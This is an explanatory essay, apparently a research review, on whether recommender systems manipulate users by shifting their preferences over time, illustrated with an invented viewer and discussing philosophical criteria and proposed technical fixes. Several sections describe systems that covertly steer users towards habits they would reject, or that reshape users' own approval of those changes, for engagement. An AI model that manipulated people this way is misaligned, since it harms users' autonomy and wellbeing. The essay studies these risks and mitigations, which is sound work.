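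In this early version, the manipulator must have aims. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces aims with functions so that the definition also covers software. A recommender may have the function of keeping people watching even if no individual intended its effect on them. Klenk's example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which recommends videos that people will watch, whether or not they have any reason to.

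On this view, the app manipulated Ruth on the first night. It chose the film because she was likely to watch it, and would have chosen it whether or not she had any reason to. Every step was already manipulative, though trivially so, so there is no puzzle about how harmless steps add up to manipulation. But by this standard much of ordinary life is manipulative too, including much of advertising and the way parents get small children to put on their coats. Klenk accepts this, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. An act is either manipulative or not, but how wrong it is can vary. The months of late nights could then be a serious wrong even though each night was a very small one.

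Susser and colleagues would not accept the father's guilt trip as manipulation. They think that if a person knows about an influence and cannot resist it, she has been coerced, and if she could have resisted but didn't, she has acted on bad reasons. Neither description fits Ruth well. Suppose she has learned why the app starts the next film automatically. At midnight the film still starts, and she is just as tired as before. It would be odd to say that the app coerces her, since nothing bad happens if she puts the phone down. But "bad reasons" doesn't seem right either if she thinks she has no good reason to watch and watches anyway.

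Some philosophers therefore hold that a fully visible influence can still be manipulative, because knowing about a weakness does not always remove it. The people who limited their own app use in the phone experiment seem to have known they had trouble stopping, but knowing had not been enough to help them stop. If awareness doesn't protect people, a notice explaining how a feed works would not prevent manipulation.

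### Criteria for AI systems

Philosophers usually have a human manipulator in mind, whose purposes we can at least guess at. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) collects four criteria from earlier work for judging cases where a system influences people in ways its designers did not plan. The table applies them to one of Ruth's evenings and to the whole period from October to the summer.

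| Criterion | One evening | October to the summer |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive: does influencing her improve the system's score in training? | Yes, if the score counts viewing, because a film she watches earns more than one she skips | Yes, if the score also counts viewing in later months, so that a change in her habits pays off |
| Intent: does the system choose its actions for their effect on her, reliably and not by accident? | It may only predict what she will watch next | It would have to select films for how they affect what she watches later |
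| Covertness: how far is she unaware of the influence? | She knows that the app chose the film, but not exactly why | She would have to notice a pattern spread over hundreds of evenings |
| Harm: is she worse off than she would have been otherwise? | She loses some sleep | She loses the class and gains a hobby, so it depends on what she would have done without the app and on how we value the two |

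How far ahead a system optimises matters a good deal. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender cannot make anyone addicted in a single step, but one optimising over many steps could attempt it. Such a system could have an incentive to bring about the whole change even if it gained nothing from the first few nights, and it might even lose a little at first, as the recommender in the user-tampering simulation did.

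Each criterion is hard to apply. A system can have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, perhaps because it had too little data to learn how. Researchers do not agree on how to measure a machine's intent, but if they leave intent out, a system that tries something harmful once at random will count as manipulative. People may know that an algorithm ranks their videos without knowing how, and it isn't clear which kind of ignorance matters. Judging harm requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Without the app, Ruth might have slept, used a competitor's app, or read novels until one in the morning.

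Carroll and colleagues do not combine the criteria into a single definition, though they think covertness is probably necessary. The table suggests why we might judge one evening differently from the whole period. The answers for a single evening are little evidence of whether the system was scored on later months, and the greatest harms appear only after many evenings.

### Does consent add up?

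The claim that small influences can amount to manipulation seems to rest on an argument like this:

1. Ruth agreed to every step.
2. If someone had offered her the whole change in October, she would have refused.
3. So she never agreed to the whole change.
4. So she was the victim of manipulation.

The inference to the third line is sound. Suppose Ruth is always willing to fall asleep ten minutes later than the night before if the film is good enough. Nine such nights take her from half past eleven to one o'clock. If she had to choose between those two bedtimes, she would choose half past eleven without hesitation. Her choices are consistent, because each night she compares her bedtime only with the previous night's, not with October's. Agreeing to each ten-minute delay therefore doesn't commit her to accepting the full change, which she never considered.

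The fourth line doesn't follow, however. A new baby, a noisy neighbour or a gripping series of novels could also have moved her bedtime by ninety minutes, ten minutes at a time. She would not have agreed to the total change in those cases either, yet nobody would have manipulated her. Adding that the result was bad for her doesn't fix the argument, because manipulation can do people good, as in the case of the friends who shared articles about calories, and plenty of harm comes from bad luck.

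Whether a series of small steps counts as manipulation can depend on why someone took them. Suppose a colleague of Ruth's wants her place in a Portuguese class, which is full. Every Tuesday he asks her out for a drink. Each invitation is friendly and easy to refuse, but she often accepts, falls behind and drops out. This colleague has manipulated her, but one who made the same invitations because he enjoyed her company would not have, even if she had dropped out as a result.

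Whether any single invitation manipulated her depends on what counts as part of the invitation. If it is only the words he said, then none did, because the other colleague said the same words. If it includes his reason for saying them, then every invitation was manipulative from the start, and the series only made this visible. So it is a little misleading to say that a gradual change can be manipulation when none of its steps is, though each step can look innocent to anyone who considers it alone, including the person taking it.

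Two feeds could differ in the same way. One is scored on whether Ruth watches the next film, and has no data on what happens after that. The other is scored on how much she watches over the following six months, and has learned that people who stay up late in October watch more in March. Both might show her the same films in the same order. The later change in Ruth helps to explain why the second feed showed her those films, but it is only a side effect of the first. Sunstein's test might count both feeds as manipulative, since neither gave her a chance to reflect on the change as a whole, and Klenk's definition certainly covers both. But the case for calling the whole change manipulation, and not merely each night's recommendation, is much stronger for the second feed, because the change raised its score.

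### Television and new towns

Defenders of recommenders often say that everything around us shapes us. If Ruth had moved to a town with a motorcycle track and no language school, she might have ended up with the same friends and the same hobby, and she could hardly accuse the town of manipulating her. The OECD article accepts that every environment influences people by making some options obvious and hiding others. Susser and colleagues similarly think that autonomous people are only part authors of their lives, because other people and institutions always affect which options they have.

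The defence shows that influence alone is not manipulation, but not that all influences are alike. Ruth's town does not change in response to her. If she lost interest in motorcycles, the track would stay where it was, and nothing would replace it to keep her up at night. A television channel responds to its audience by dropping programmes that few people watch, but it shows everyone the same schedule. Susser and colleagues note that television adverts mostly exploit weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, whereas online systems can exploit those of one person. It is also usually easy to say who profits from an online system, which is often hard with influences like the stereotypes that discourage girls from studying engineering.

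One way to tell these influences apart is to ask what would happen if the person stopped responding. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar test for whether a system is an agent, which is whether it would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. If motorbike films stopped keeping Ruth awake, a recommender scored on viewing would soon switch to cookery, chess or whatever else kept her watching, and the late nights would continue. That is good evidence that it shows her films because they keep her up late, or at least because they keep her watching. A town would not adapt to her in this way, although a bartender who knows her well might.

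But an optimising system need not be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises so that pupils learn more. It works only if it changes what pupils believe, and nobody would want it to stop doing so. Ruth could likewise ask an app to get her to practise Portuguese every evening, and the app might use all its data about her to do so. She would have chosen the goal and would know that the app was working towards it.

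Optimisation does not make a system irresistible either. In the experiments on nudges and feeds, most people did not change their behaviour in response to most of the influences that researchers tested. This is evidence against the OECD article's conclusion that "humans don't stand a chance" against an algorithm with a detailed history and enormous computing power. An attempt at manipulation can fail, and a system that adapts to each user may simply get more attempts.

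### When nobody intended it

A company could reply that it never meant to change Ruth's life. For Susser and colleagues, that would be a good defence if true, because they exclude influences that are hidden by accident. On Klenk's later view, it would make no difference, because what matters is how the system selects its recommendations. Carroll and colleagues attribute an intermediate position to the philosopher Marcia Baron, on which a manipulator must intend to achieve something but may be reckless about how. A company that wants people to watch more and doesn't care how its software makes that happen might well fit that description.

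It also matters when the company learns what its system does, because an effect that was accidental at first can later become manipulation without any change to what users see. The Chinese video platform's sleep reminders seem to have increased late-night use by accident. Suppose a platform now ran the same campaign because it wanted that increase. Viewers would see the same friendly videos and wrongly assume that the platform was concerned about their sleep, and the platform would be relying on that mistake. This is very close to the example of the alcohol industry and the cigarette packets.

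Large companies can also select for an effect without anyone noticing it. Engineers try many versions of a recommender and keep those that bring people back. Carroll and colleagues warn that this retraining and adjustment may favour long-term manipulation even when each version is trained only on short-term results. If users slept less as a result, every engineer could honestly deny having wanted that. It would be strange if nobody were responsible for a decision because it was spread across enough people and software, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for their systems, whatever we say about a machine's intent.

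### Feeling manipulated

The OECD article's claim covers only changes that people can perceive as manipulation. According to Susser and colleagues, people feel manipulated when they don't fully understand why they acted as they did, or whose ends they were serving. Both kinds of uncertainty are common after any large change. Someone who marries too young or stays too long in a job may feel the same way even if nobody manipulated them.

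People can also be manipulated without noticing. Most participants in the experiment with hostile posts on X noticed no difference, although their feelings towards the other party had shifted. The more completely an influence has changed what someone wants, the less likely they may be to object to it.

On Susser and colleagues' account, Ruth could have been a victim of manipulation even if she would have given up Portuguese by Easter anyway, because manipulation interferes with how a person makes a decision, whatever the outcome. They quote the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his apartment even if a decorator would do it better, because he wants it to reflect his own taste. Ruth might feel the same about choosing her hobbies. Klenk also distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated, so an app could act manipulatively towards someone who ignored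 it.

Surveys about manipulation therefore need careful interpretation. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may be wrong about how a system works, and that asking whether an app has changed them could lead some to say yes. Randomly assigning people to different feeds would help. Suppose that 30% of people say an app has steered them after months with a feed that promotes long films at night, and 25% say so after months with a feed that doesn't. Only the difference of five percentage points can be due to the promotion, and even that would measure how many people felt steered by it, not how many the app had manipulated. Researchers could also ask people what they want from an app before they use it and whether they approve of the changes afterwards, but approval is a separate question from manipulation.

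To find out whether Ruth's app manipulated her, someone would have to know what its software was scored on, over what period, and what the company knew about people who stayed up late. Those records are private, and some may not exist. By the summer, it may be impossible to reconstruct what Ruth saw in October. Carroll and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholar Lauren Willis that companies that personalise on this scale create so many different experiences that they may be unable to monitor them all or recover them later.

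## Which changes would people endorse, and who bears the cost of the rest?

Ruth may never find out whether the app manipulated her, but she can still say whether she is glad of the change. The OECD article doesn't explain how to tell the changes people want from the ones they don't.

Ruth likes motorbike films, but she might be proud of that or wish she could stop. Asking her only what she likes would not reveal which. Ashton and Franklin therefore cross-tabulate people's likes and dislikes with their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. The table uses their labels with new examples.

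| | She likes something | She dislikes something |
|---|---|---|
| She is glad to have this preference | "Righteous pleasure": she enjoys the films and thinks they are good for her | "Righteous hatred": she can't stand betting adverts and is pleased about it |
| She wishes she didn't have it | "Guilty pleasure": she enjoys the films and wishes she didn't | "Guilty hatred": she hates grammar exercises and wishes she enjoyed them |

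One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because so much good cooking contains them. They call such a wish about one's future preferences a conative preference. It differs slightly from disliking a preference one has now, because someone can be a little ashamed of enjoying trashy television without wanting to stop enjoying it. A recipe app that stopped showing him mushrooms because he skipped them would not change his tastes, but it would still fail him by leaving him with a dislike he wanted to lose. A rule that no app may ever change anyone's preferences would therefore prevent some changes that people want.

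People also care how a change comes about. Ashton and Franklin call this a preference-change preference. The mushroom-hater might be happy to start liking mushrooms by eating in good restaurants, but not because a supermarket had secretly paid his friends to praise them. Ruth might have welcomed a new hobby in October but still objected to getting one by losing sleep.

None of these higher preferences automatically takes priority. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not override a strong ordinary preference, so an app should not hide detective novels from someone just because they vaguely feel they ought to enjoy Proust. They also question the common idea that our true preferences are those we would have after calm reflection with all the facts. Some people feel most like themselves when they are excited or angry, and deciding which state should count already expresses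 a meta-preference.

### Before or after?

In October Ruth would have turned down a life with motorbikes and no Portuguese, but by the summer she prefers it. Whether she approves of the change depends on when we ask her, as it does for many people.

| | Glad of the change afterwards | Sorry about it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it beforehand | A woman asks an app to help her learn to enjoy running, and a year later she loves it | A man asks an app to get him interested in share trading, and a year later he thinks about prices all day and wishes he had never started |
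| Did not want it beforehand | Ruth gives up Portuguese for motorbikes | A student who dreaded becoming someone who bets on football now bets every weekend and hates it |

The student has an obvious complaint, while the runner has none. The trader got what he asked for, so he can hardly accuse the app of overriding his wishes, but he could reasonably expect it to stop once he had changed his mind. Ruth's case is the hard one because the change itself led her to approve of it.

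Thaler and Sunstein's test for a nudge is whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein divides the cases into three groups, and Luke and Ted are examples from two of these groups. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, so he is grateful for his doctor's text messages. Ted smokes and wishes he had never started, and the pictures on cigarette packets finally make him quit. Both men wanted the result before the nudge and still want it afterwards. Problems like Ted's are common. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control problem, 70% said they did.

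The third group contains people like Mary, who would be content with whichever health plan her employer chose. People whose preferences a nudge has reversed raise a similar difficulty. Jonathan used to enjoy chatting on his phone while driving. He stopped after seeing some vivid warnings, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. He belongs in the same cell of the table as Ruth, yet hardly anyone would say that showing him the warnings wronged him. Presumably he never wanted to crash, and the warnings gave him accurate information about how to avoid it. He still wants to stay alive and has only changed his mind about phone calls at the wheel. Ruth may have lost all desire to talk to her sister's in-laws, though the films about carburettors gave her no reason to lose it.

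Even for people like Mary and Jonathan, the test excludes some nudges. If a cafeteria moved salads to the front and an employee ended up disliking them, she would not be better off by her own judgment. But any nudge that made people like the result would pass the test.

### Becoming a parent

Philosophers have studied this problem mostly through larger changes. A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and also changes her core preferences or goals (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Transformative Experience*). Examples include falling in love for the first time and having a child. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) concede that Sunstein's test has no single answer for such experiences, because people might be happy either way.

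Appealing to meta-preferences does not solve this problem. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021) points out that parents often come to prefer having had the particular child they had, and that a person's meta-preferences may also differ before and after the decision. For example, a woman may be glad that she puts her work first, and two years later be equally glad that she no longer does.

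Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, tries to repair the test. He imagines a government that nudges a childless person to adopt, and gives two versions of the story, with invented numbers for how much the person values life with and without a child.

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
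| Unhappy Parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

In both versions, someone who doesn't adopt keeps the values they started with.

If we ask only afterwards, Happy Parent approves of the nudge. Pettigrew at first thinks this is the wrong result, because the government pushed someone towards a life they didn't want and relied on the push to change their mind. Requiring approval both before and after would block the nudge for Happy Parent, who initially preferred to stay childless. But Unhappy Parent slightly prefers parenthood at both times, so the nudge passes, even though it takes them from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12.

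Pettigrew's solution starts from the idea that whoever makes a decision makes it on behalf of all their past, present and future selves. They should therefore judge each life by a weighted average of what those selves think of it. Suppose the present self counts for three quarters and the future self for one quarter. The value of adopting is then

Happy Parent: (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38, compared with 12 for staying childless

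Unhappy Parent: (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99, compared with 120 for staying childless

On this view, a nudge is legitimate if the averages favour it both before and after, using the weights the person holds at each time. The test stops Unhappy Parent from making a bad mistake. The nudge for Happy Parent also passes, although Pettigrew began by treating it as a clear case of government overreach. On his numbers, Happy Parent's future self needs a weight of only a little over one thirtieth for the average to favour the nudge.

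This is a weakness if we apply the test to recommenders, because it favours changes that turn people into enthusiasts. A system that made people ecstatic about collecting bottle tops would pass with almost any weights. More ordinary changes are less likely to pass. Suppose that in October Ruth values a life with Portuguese at 10 and one with motorbikes at 6, and that by the summer she values the motorbikes at 12. If her October self counts for three quarters, the motorbikes average 7.5, which is less than 10, so the change fails. To approve of the change in October, she would have to give her future self more than two thirds of the weight.

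Most people have never settled on any such weights. For them, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if there were strong evidence that they would have chosen weights that favoured it. He worries about letting a government shape what its citizens want, not about whether people form their goals entirely by themselves, since nobody does. He adds that the same worry may apply to any actor with great power over someone's life. A platform that chooses what people watch for two hours a day might well be such an actor. It would also struggle to gather the evidence, because what Ruth watched in October is very weak evidence of how much she cared what she would think in July.

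### The fox and the grapes

The class was full by the time Ruth thought of going back, so she may have lost interest in Portuguese because she could no longer take it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster named this process after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He called the result an adaptive preference, meaning one that a person has unconsciously changed to fit the available options.

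People can also adjust to their limits on purpose. A violinist who is losing her hearing might take up painting and work at enjoying it. Elster calls this character planning and thinks there is nothing wrong with it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees but argues that Elster never explained what makes unconscious adjustment worse. It can't just be that the process is unconscious, because hunger also arises unconsciously and nobody thinks it threatens our autonomy.

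It also can't be that the violinist's higher-order preferences approve of her new taste. Colburn borrows a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, about a woman brought up to believe that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she has a meta-preference to be less disobedient. If the meta-preference won, she would be content to wash the dishes and would approve of being content. Friedman thinks she would be more autonomous if she listened to her reluctance. The case is awkward for Ashton and Franklin, whose proposal relies on meta-preferences to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

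Colburn answers that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning an explanation that the person cannot be aware of. The fox would find it hard to keep believing the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because they were too high. The violinist, by contrast, knows exactly why she paints. We could test Ruth's indifference by telling her that she lost interest in Portuguese in the week she found the class was full, and that the app had put long films at the top of her feed because they kept her awake. If she then wanted to go back to Portuguese, her indifference had depended on not knowing this. If she shrugged and went out to the garage, her indifference probably hadn't depended on that, or no longer did.

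Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replied that Colburn had not established that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. It is odd to think less of someone's love of jazz because he acquired it, without noticing, from a neighbour's record player. Colburn later went further in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), proposing that satisfying a preference makes a person's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. If so, getting what she wants from motorbikes might do Ruth no good, however much she enjoyed her Sunday rides, which is hard to believe. A preference's hidden origin seems a good reason to check it, but not to dismiss it.

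### Could a system alter the endorsement too?

A recommender built to respect people's meta-preferences could still get around them by changing them, as Ashton and Franklin admit about their own proposal. If the app followed the motorbike films with videos about living for the moment, Ruth might come to think that people who plan their evenings months ahead are rather sad. She would then approve both of having dropped the class and of being the kind of person who drops classes.

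Nobody knows how easily a system could do this. Ashton and Franklin believe that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. Seeing a burger restaurant may change what someone wants to eat without changing her wish to be healthy, though a long illness might change that wish too. Their view is plausible, but it rests on a philosopher's argument rather than an experiment, and a brief temptation is weak evidence about the effects of a feed that someone has used for years.

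The natural reply is to consider how a change came about as well as whether the person approves of it. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, object to any test that relies on approval after the event. They discuss a proposal to give cafeteria customers smaller plates, on the grounds that large plates bias people towards taking too much. Customers were just as satisfied with the small plates, but this doesn't show that the change removed a bias. People may use plate size to judge how much it is polite to take, in which case the small plates introduced a bias.

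Fabian and Dold would rely instead on what they call agentic preferences, which people form by trying something, noticing how it makes them feel, and adjusting. In their example, a woman who wants to be an astronaut joins a gymnastics club and takes a course in astrochemistry. She loves the course but keeps finding excuses to miss the gym. If missing the gym makes her miserable, she may still want to go into space and need a different sport. If it doesn't bother her, perhaps she would be happier in a laboratory. The preference she ends up with is likely to last, because she has tested it against her reactions.

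Ruth tried motorbike films and noticed that she enjoyed them. But she never got a fair trial of the class, because from November onwards she was tired whenever she went. A feed can distort this kind of learning without hiding anything, by making one option less enjoyable than it would otherwise be.

Looking at the process does not fully answer the objection, since a system could change people's opinions about which processes are acceptable. One option is to ask them before the system has had much chance to influence them, but that gives the earlier self a veto over the later one, and earlier selves can be badly wrong. A boy raised in a strict sect might say at fifteen that no book from outside should change his mind. Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a past self whose values they now find morally abhorrent, but a system that had altered someone's morals could exploit that exception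 too.

Requiring two kinds of approval would be safer: the earlier self would have to accept the kinds of influence used, and the later self would have to approve after learning what happened. Both approvals together would be harder to obtain by manipulation than either one alone. But this requirement would also rule out some changes for the better, as the example of the boy from the sect shows.

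### What people say they want from a feed

Researchers have asked people whether they approve of what a feed shows them, which is easier to ask than whether they approve of how it has changed them. Hardly anyone has asked the second question. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then read these posts in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see posts like them.

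Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting whether people would do things like reply, repost or linger. In the company's own tests, it made people spend more time on the site, so by that measure users preferred it. But when Milli and colleagues asked users, they rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent posts, and its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political posts expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than the recent ones, and they made readers angrier too.

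Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten posts they had rated most highly. It contained less anger and less hostility between parties than Twitter's selection. But nearly all of the reduction came from dropping posts by the other side, including attacks on the reader's own party. Attacks on the other party remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally popular posts by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell a good deal without displacing posts by the other side.

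The custom feeds could draw on only about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked, so a real platform might do better or worse. The users were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. As in the later experiment on X, the algorithm may have influenced even the list of recent posts by affecting which accounts people followed. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a system can raise engagement while serving people's stated preferences hardly any better, or even worse. It doesn't show whether people would endorse who they became after a year of reading such posts.

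### Staying because everyone else stays

A person can also have a clear, settled wish to be rid of something and keep using it for sensible reasons. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, reports an experiment on TikTok and Instagram with American college students. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives the figures for more than 1,000 of these students.

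The researchers asked students how much money they would need to give up an app for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they might later draw a sum at random and offer it to any student whose answers implied they would accept. The average TikTok user wanted $55 if everyone else carried on as usual, but only $39 if the other participants at the same university were getting offers too. When asked about a four-week break for all participants at the university at once, the average user was willing to pay $24 to make it happen.

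Compared with a campus where nobody uses TikTok, the average user values using the app along with everyone else at −$24, and being the only one off it at −$79. Students therefore stay on because leaving alone would make them worse off, not because they lack self-control. For Instagram, the corresponding figures are −$6 and −$53.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment the average user needs to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
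| What the average user would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay something for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Non-users who would pay something for everyone to leave | 83% | 56% |
| Users who say they would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% |

Bursztyn and colleagues use the term "product market trap" for a product that people feel pressed to use because others use it, although they would prefer that it did not exist. Among Instagram users who felt this way, 76% said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Among TikTok users who felt this way, 40% gave that as their main reason and 31% said entertainment. Only 5% of students wanted a world without a maps app, which has no social side.

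The TikTok figures are not quite consistent, since most users would have paid for a shared break but only a third preferred a world without the app. Some people may want four weeks off with their friends without wanting TikTok gone for good, so the payments are better evidence about a pause than about abolition. The results also come only from students, who probably have more to lose than older users by missing what their peers are talking about.

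People can fall into a trap of this kind without their preferences changing. A student might have disliked the platform from the start, joined because her friends did, and now spend two hours a day on it. Her life has changed a great deal in a way she would not endorse at any point.

### Who pays?

Franklin and his co-authors describe unwelcome changes as negative externalities, and they also call preference change itself "an externality of behavior change". Ruth's case involves three kinds of harm, but only one falls on somebody outside her dealings with the app, as an externality should.

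Suppose Ruth shares a flat with Callum, who gets up at five for work. Between January and June, she watches many extra films, and the enjoyment is worth £240 to her. The films wake Callum on 40 nights, and he would have paid £3 a night for quiet. Ruth is often too tired for the Saturday shifts she used to work, which costs her £150 in pay, but she takes only £50 of that into account when she picks up the phone at midnight. She also pays the app £5 a month for a bedtime setting that is supposed to stop recommendations at eleven but doesn't work.

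| Cost | Who bears it | Amount | What kind of cost it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken sleep | Callum | £120 | An externality, because he has no dealings with the app |
| Lost pay that she ignored at midnight | Ruth, later on | £100 | An internality, a cost that people impose on their later selves and neglect when choosing |
| Fees for a setting that failed | Ruth, as a customer | £30 | An uncompensated loss inside the transaction |

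The £50 of lost pay belongs to none of these, because Ruth did consider it and thought watching was worth the money.

Ruth comes out £60 ahead (£240 less £150 and £30), and in July she could review all the figures and honestly say she was glad. But Callum has lost £120, so the household is £60 worse off. Asking only Ruth would not reveal this, whether in October, in July or at both times. Milli and colleagues' custom feeds raise the same problem on a larger scale, because people got the posts they wanted and the feeds still included attacks on their opponents. Students who love TikTok may endorse everything about it while making life harder for those who stay off it.

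One could still call Ruth's lost pay an externality if a person is a collection of selves, as Pettigrew thinks, because the Ruth who watches at midnight imposes the loss on a different Ruth in the morning. He notes that people who don't save for old age tend to attract moral disapproval, as if they had been selfish towards someone else. But the two Ruths share a phone and a bank account, and the earlier one can make rules for herself that she could never make for a stranger, which matters when we look for a remedy.

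Headphones at £20 would solve Callum's problem, saving him £120 and leaving Ruth's evenings as they were. Two people in a flat can arrange this between themselves, but a million users and the people around them cannot, so economists often recommend taxing activities that harm others. Bursztyn and colleagues explain why a tax on social media would be harder to design than one on pollution. Every user who left because of the tax would make the app a little duller for those who remained and a little easier for everyone else to avoid. In their sample, a tax heavy enough to end all use would have left people better off on average. They don't recommend that, since many students value the apps. They prefer restricting features that make it worse to be without an account, such as TikTok's practice of hiding comments from people who don't have one.

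Headphones would do nothing about the shifts. For those, Ruth needs a way to bind herself in advance, such as a limit that she sets at noon and can't lift at midnight. Many people in the phone experiment used such a tool when offered one. A tax on late viewing might also help her, but a night nurse would pay just as much for watching films that do her no harm the next day. A personal limit wouldn't help a student caught in a trap, because it would only cut her off from her friends. She needs the others to stop as well. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students could agree on hours without social media. Some of these researchers have a commercial interest in the idea, because they founded Nomo, a company that organises shared breaks.

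Because the setting failed, the company should give Ruth a refund and describe honestly what the app does. The £30 would not make up for Callum's lost sleep, and it might also be too little for Ruth. If the setting would have sent her to bed on time, its failure also caused some of the lost pay, and the company arguably owes her for that part. The OECD article also counts lost time and lost autonomy as harms in themselves. Lost time can be roughly priced, but before anyone could put a figure on lost autonomy, they would have to decide whether the Ruth of July or the Ruth of October had lost it.

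## Can a system avoid causing changes its users would reject?

Refunds, taxes and bedtime limits deal with unwelcome changes that a system is already causing. Computer scientists have also proposed ways to build recommenders that would not cause such changes. They have tested these proposals mostly in simulations, or not at all.

We can test each proposal on Ruth's case. Suppose that in October the app has to choose whether to show her mainly motorbike films or mainly language videos for the next six months. The table shows how many minutes a night she would watch each feed, depending on which version of her preferences we use. The numbers are invented.

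| Ruth's preferences | Motorbike feed | Language feed |
|---|---|---|
| As that feed would leave them by March | 80 | 50 |
| As they were in October | 30 | 50 |
| As six months of random videos would leave them | 30 | 45 |

An app scored on how much she watches in March would choose the motorbikes, by 80 minutes to 50.

### Penalising unusual changes

A company could try to predict how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on records of what people saw and what they picked. The model uses someone's history to estimate what they will like next, then uses that estimate to predict which item they will pick. This lets it stand in for the user when researchers test a new recommender. The recommender offers a list, the model picks an item, the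 pick is added to the history, and the cycle repeats for as many rounds as the researchers want.

A forecast does not show which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues name two outcomes they consider fairly safe, rather than defining bad changes: preferences that stay as they were, and preferences that develop under a random recommender. They call the second "natural preference shifts". They would prefer to compare each user with someone who could see everything on offer and choose freely, but nobody has data on such a person.

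The recommender's score then has three parts:

score = engagement judged by the preferences it produces + *v*₁ × engagement judged by the initial preferences + *v*₂ × engagement judged by the preferences a random feed would produce

In their experiments, all three parts had equal weight. For Ruth, the motorbike feed would score 80 + 30 + 30 = 140 and the language feed 50 + 50 + 45 = 145, so the app would choose the language videos. But the penalty only lowers a feed's score and doesn't rule the feed out. If the motorbike feed had left her watching 90 minutes a night, it would have scored 150 and the app would have chosen it. Like Pettigrew's test for nudges, this method can allow an unwanted change if the change makes someone enthusiastic enough.

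Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes were easier to predict, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards those tastes.

| Engagement judged by | Short-term system, no penalty | Long-term system, no penalty | Long-term system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| the preferences the system produced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
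| users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system got the most engagement by giving people tastes for things that were worth nothing to them at the start. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper describes that loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. The result is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the penalised system on the same three scores they used to judge it.

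In a harder test, they trained the system on their learned model of users instead of on the simulated users. The penalised system still scored 15.5 in total, compared with 3.4 without the penalty. However, the model sometimes overestimated scores. It estimated one unpenalised system's total at 8.9, when the true total was 6.3. A company could not check its estimates this way, because its logs do not record users' preferences.

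A random feed is also a strange standard for what is natural. On a platform with billions of videos, much of the feed would be in languages Ruth doesn't speak, and she would probably close the app. Even in the simulation, a random feed changed people's tastes, in the opposite direction from the unpenalised long-term system.

Ashton and Franklin object that such a method cannot distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. If Ruth had wanted to get interested in motorbikes so that she could talk to her father about them, the calculation would be the same, and the app would still steer her back to language videos. The method could also miss an unwelcome change. If a student would drift towards betting even under a random feed, that drift would count as safe against the random baseline, however much he dreaded it.

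### Removing the reward for changing people

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, try to ensure that a system gains nothing by changing people. They draw a diagram in which the posts a recommender chooses influence a user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks. They prove that a system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of causes runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward, so breaking the chain anywhere removes the incentive.

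They break the chain at its last link. The company would count the clicks that a separate model predicts for Ruth as she was at the start, instead of her actual clicks. In her table, only the October row would matter, and the language feed would win by 50 to 30. Making her keener on motorbikes would not raise the count, because the model would still represent her as she was in October.

Ashton and Franklin describe this as using the preferences someone would have had without the system, but their example uses a model of the user's original preferences. The difference matters if Ruth's preferences would have changed anyway. If her sister had divorced in December, Ruth might have lost interest in Portuguese even without the app, but a feed based on her October preferences would keep offering her verb drills.

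The method also depends on how engineers build the model of the original user. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that they commonly train such models on past users' clicks. Some of those users saw a series of motorbike films and became keener with each one. A model trained on their records may predict that the October Ruth would watch a tenth film, because people like her did so after the first nine had changed them. The system would then be rewarded for changing people. Everitt and colleagues had warned about this, and suggested training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own. That is difficult on a large platform, where most people have already seen thousands of other posts.

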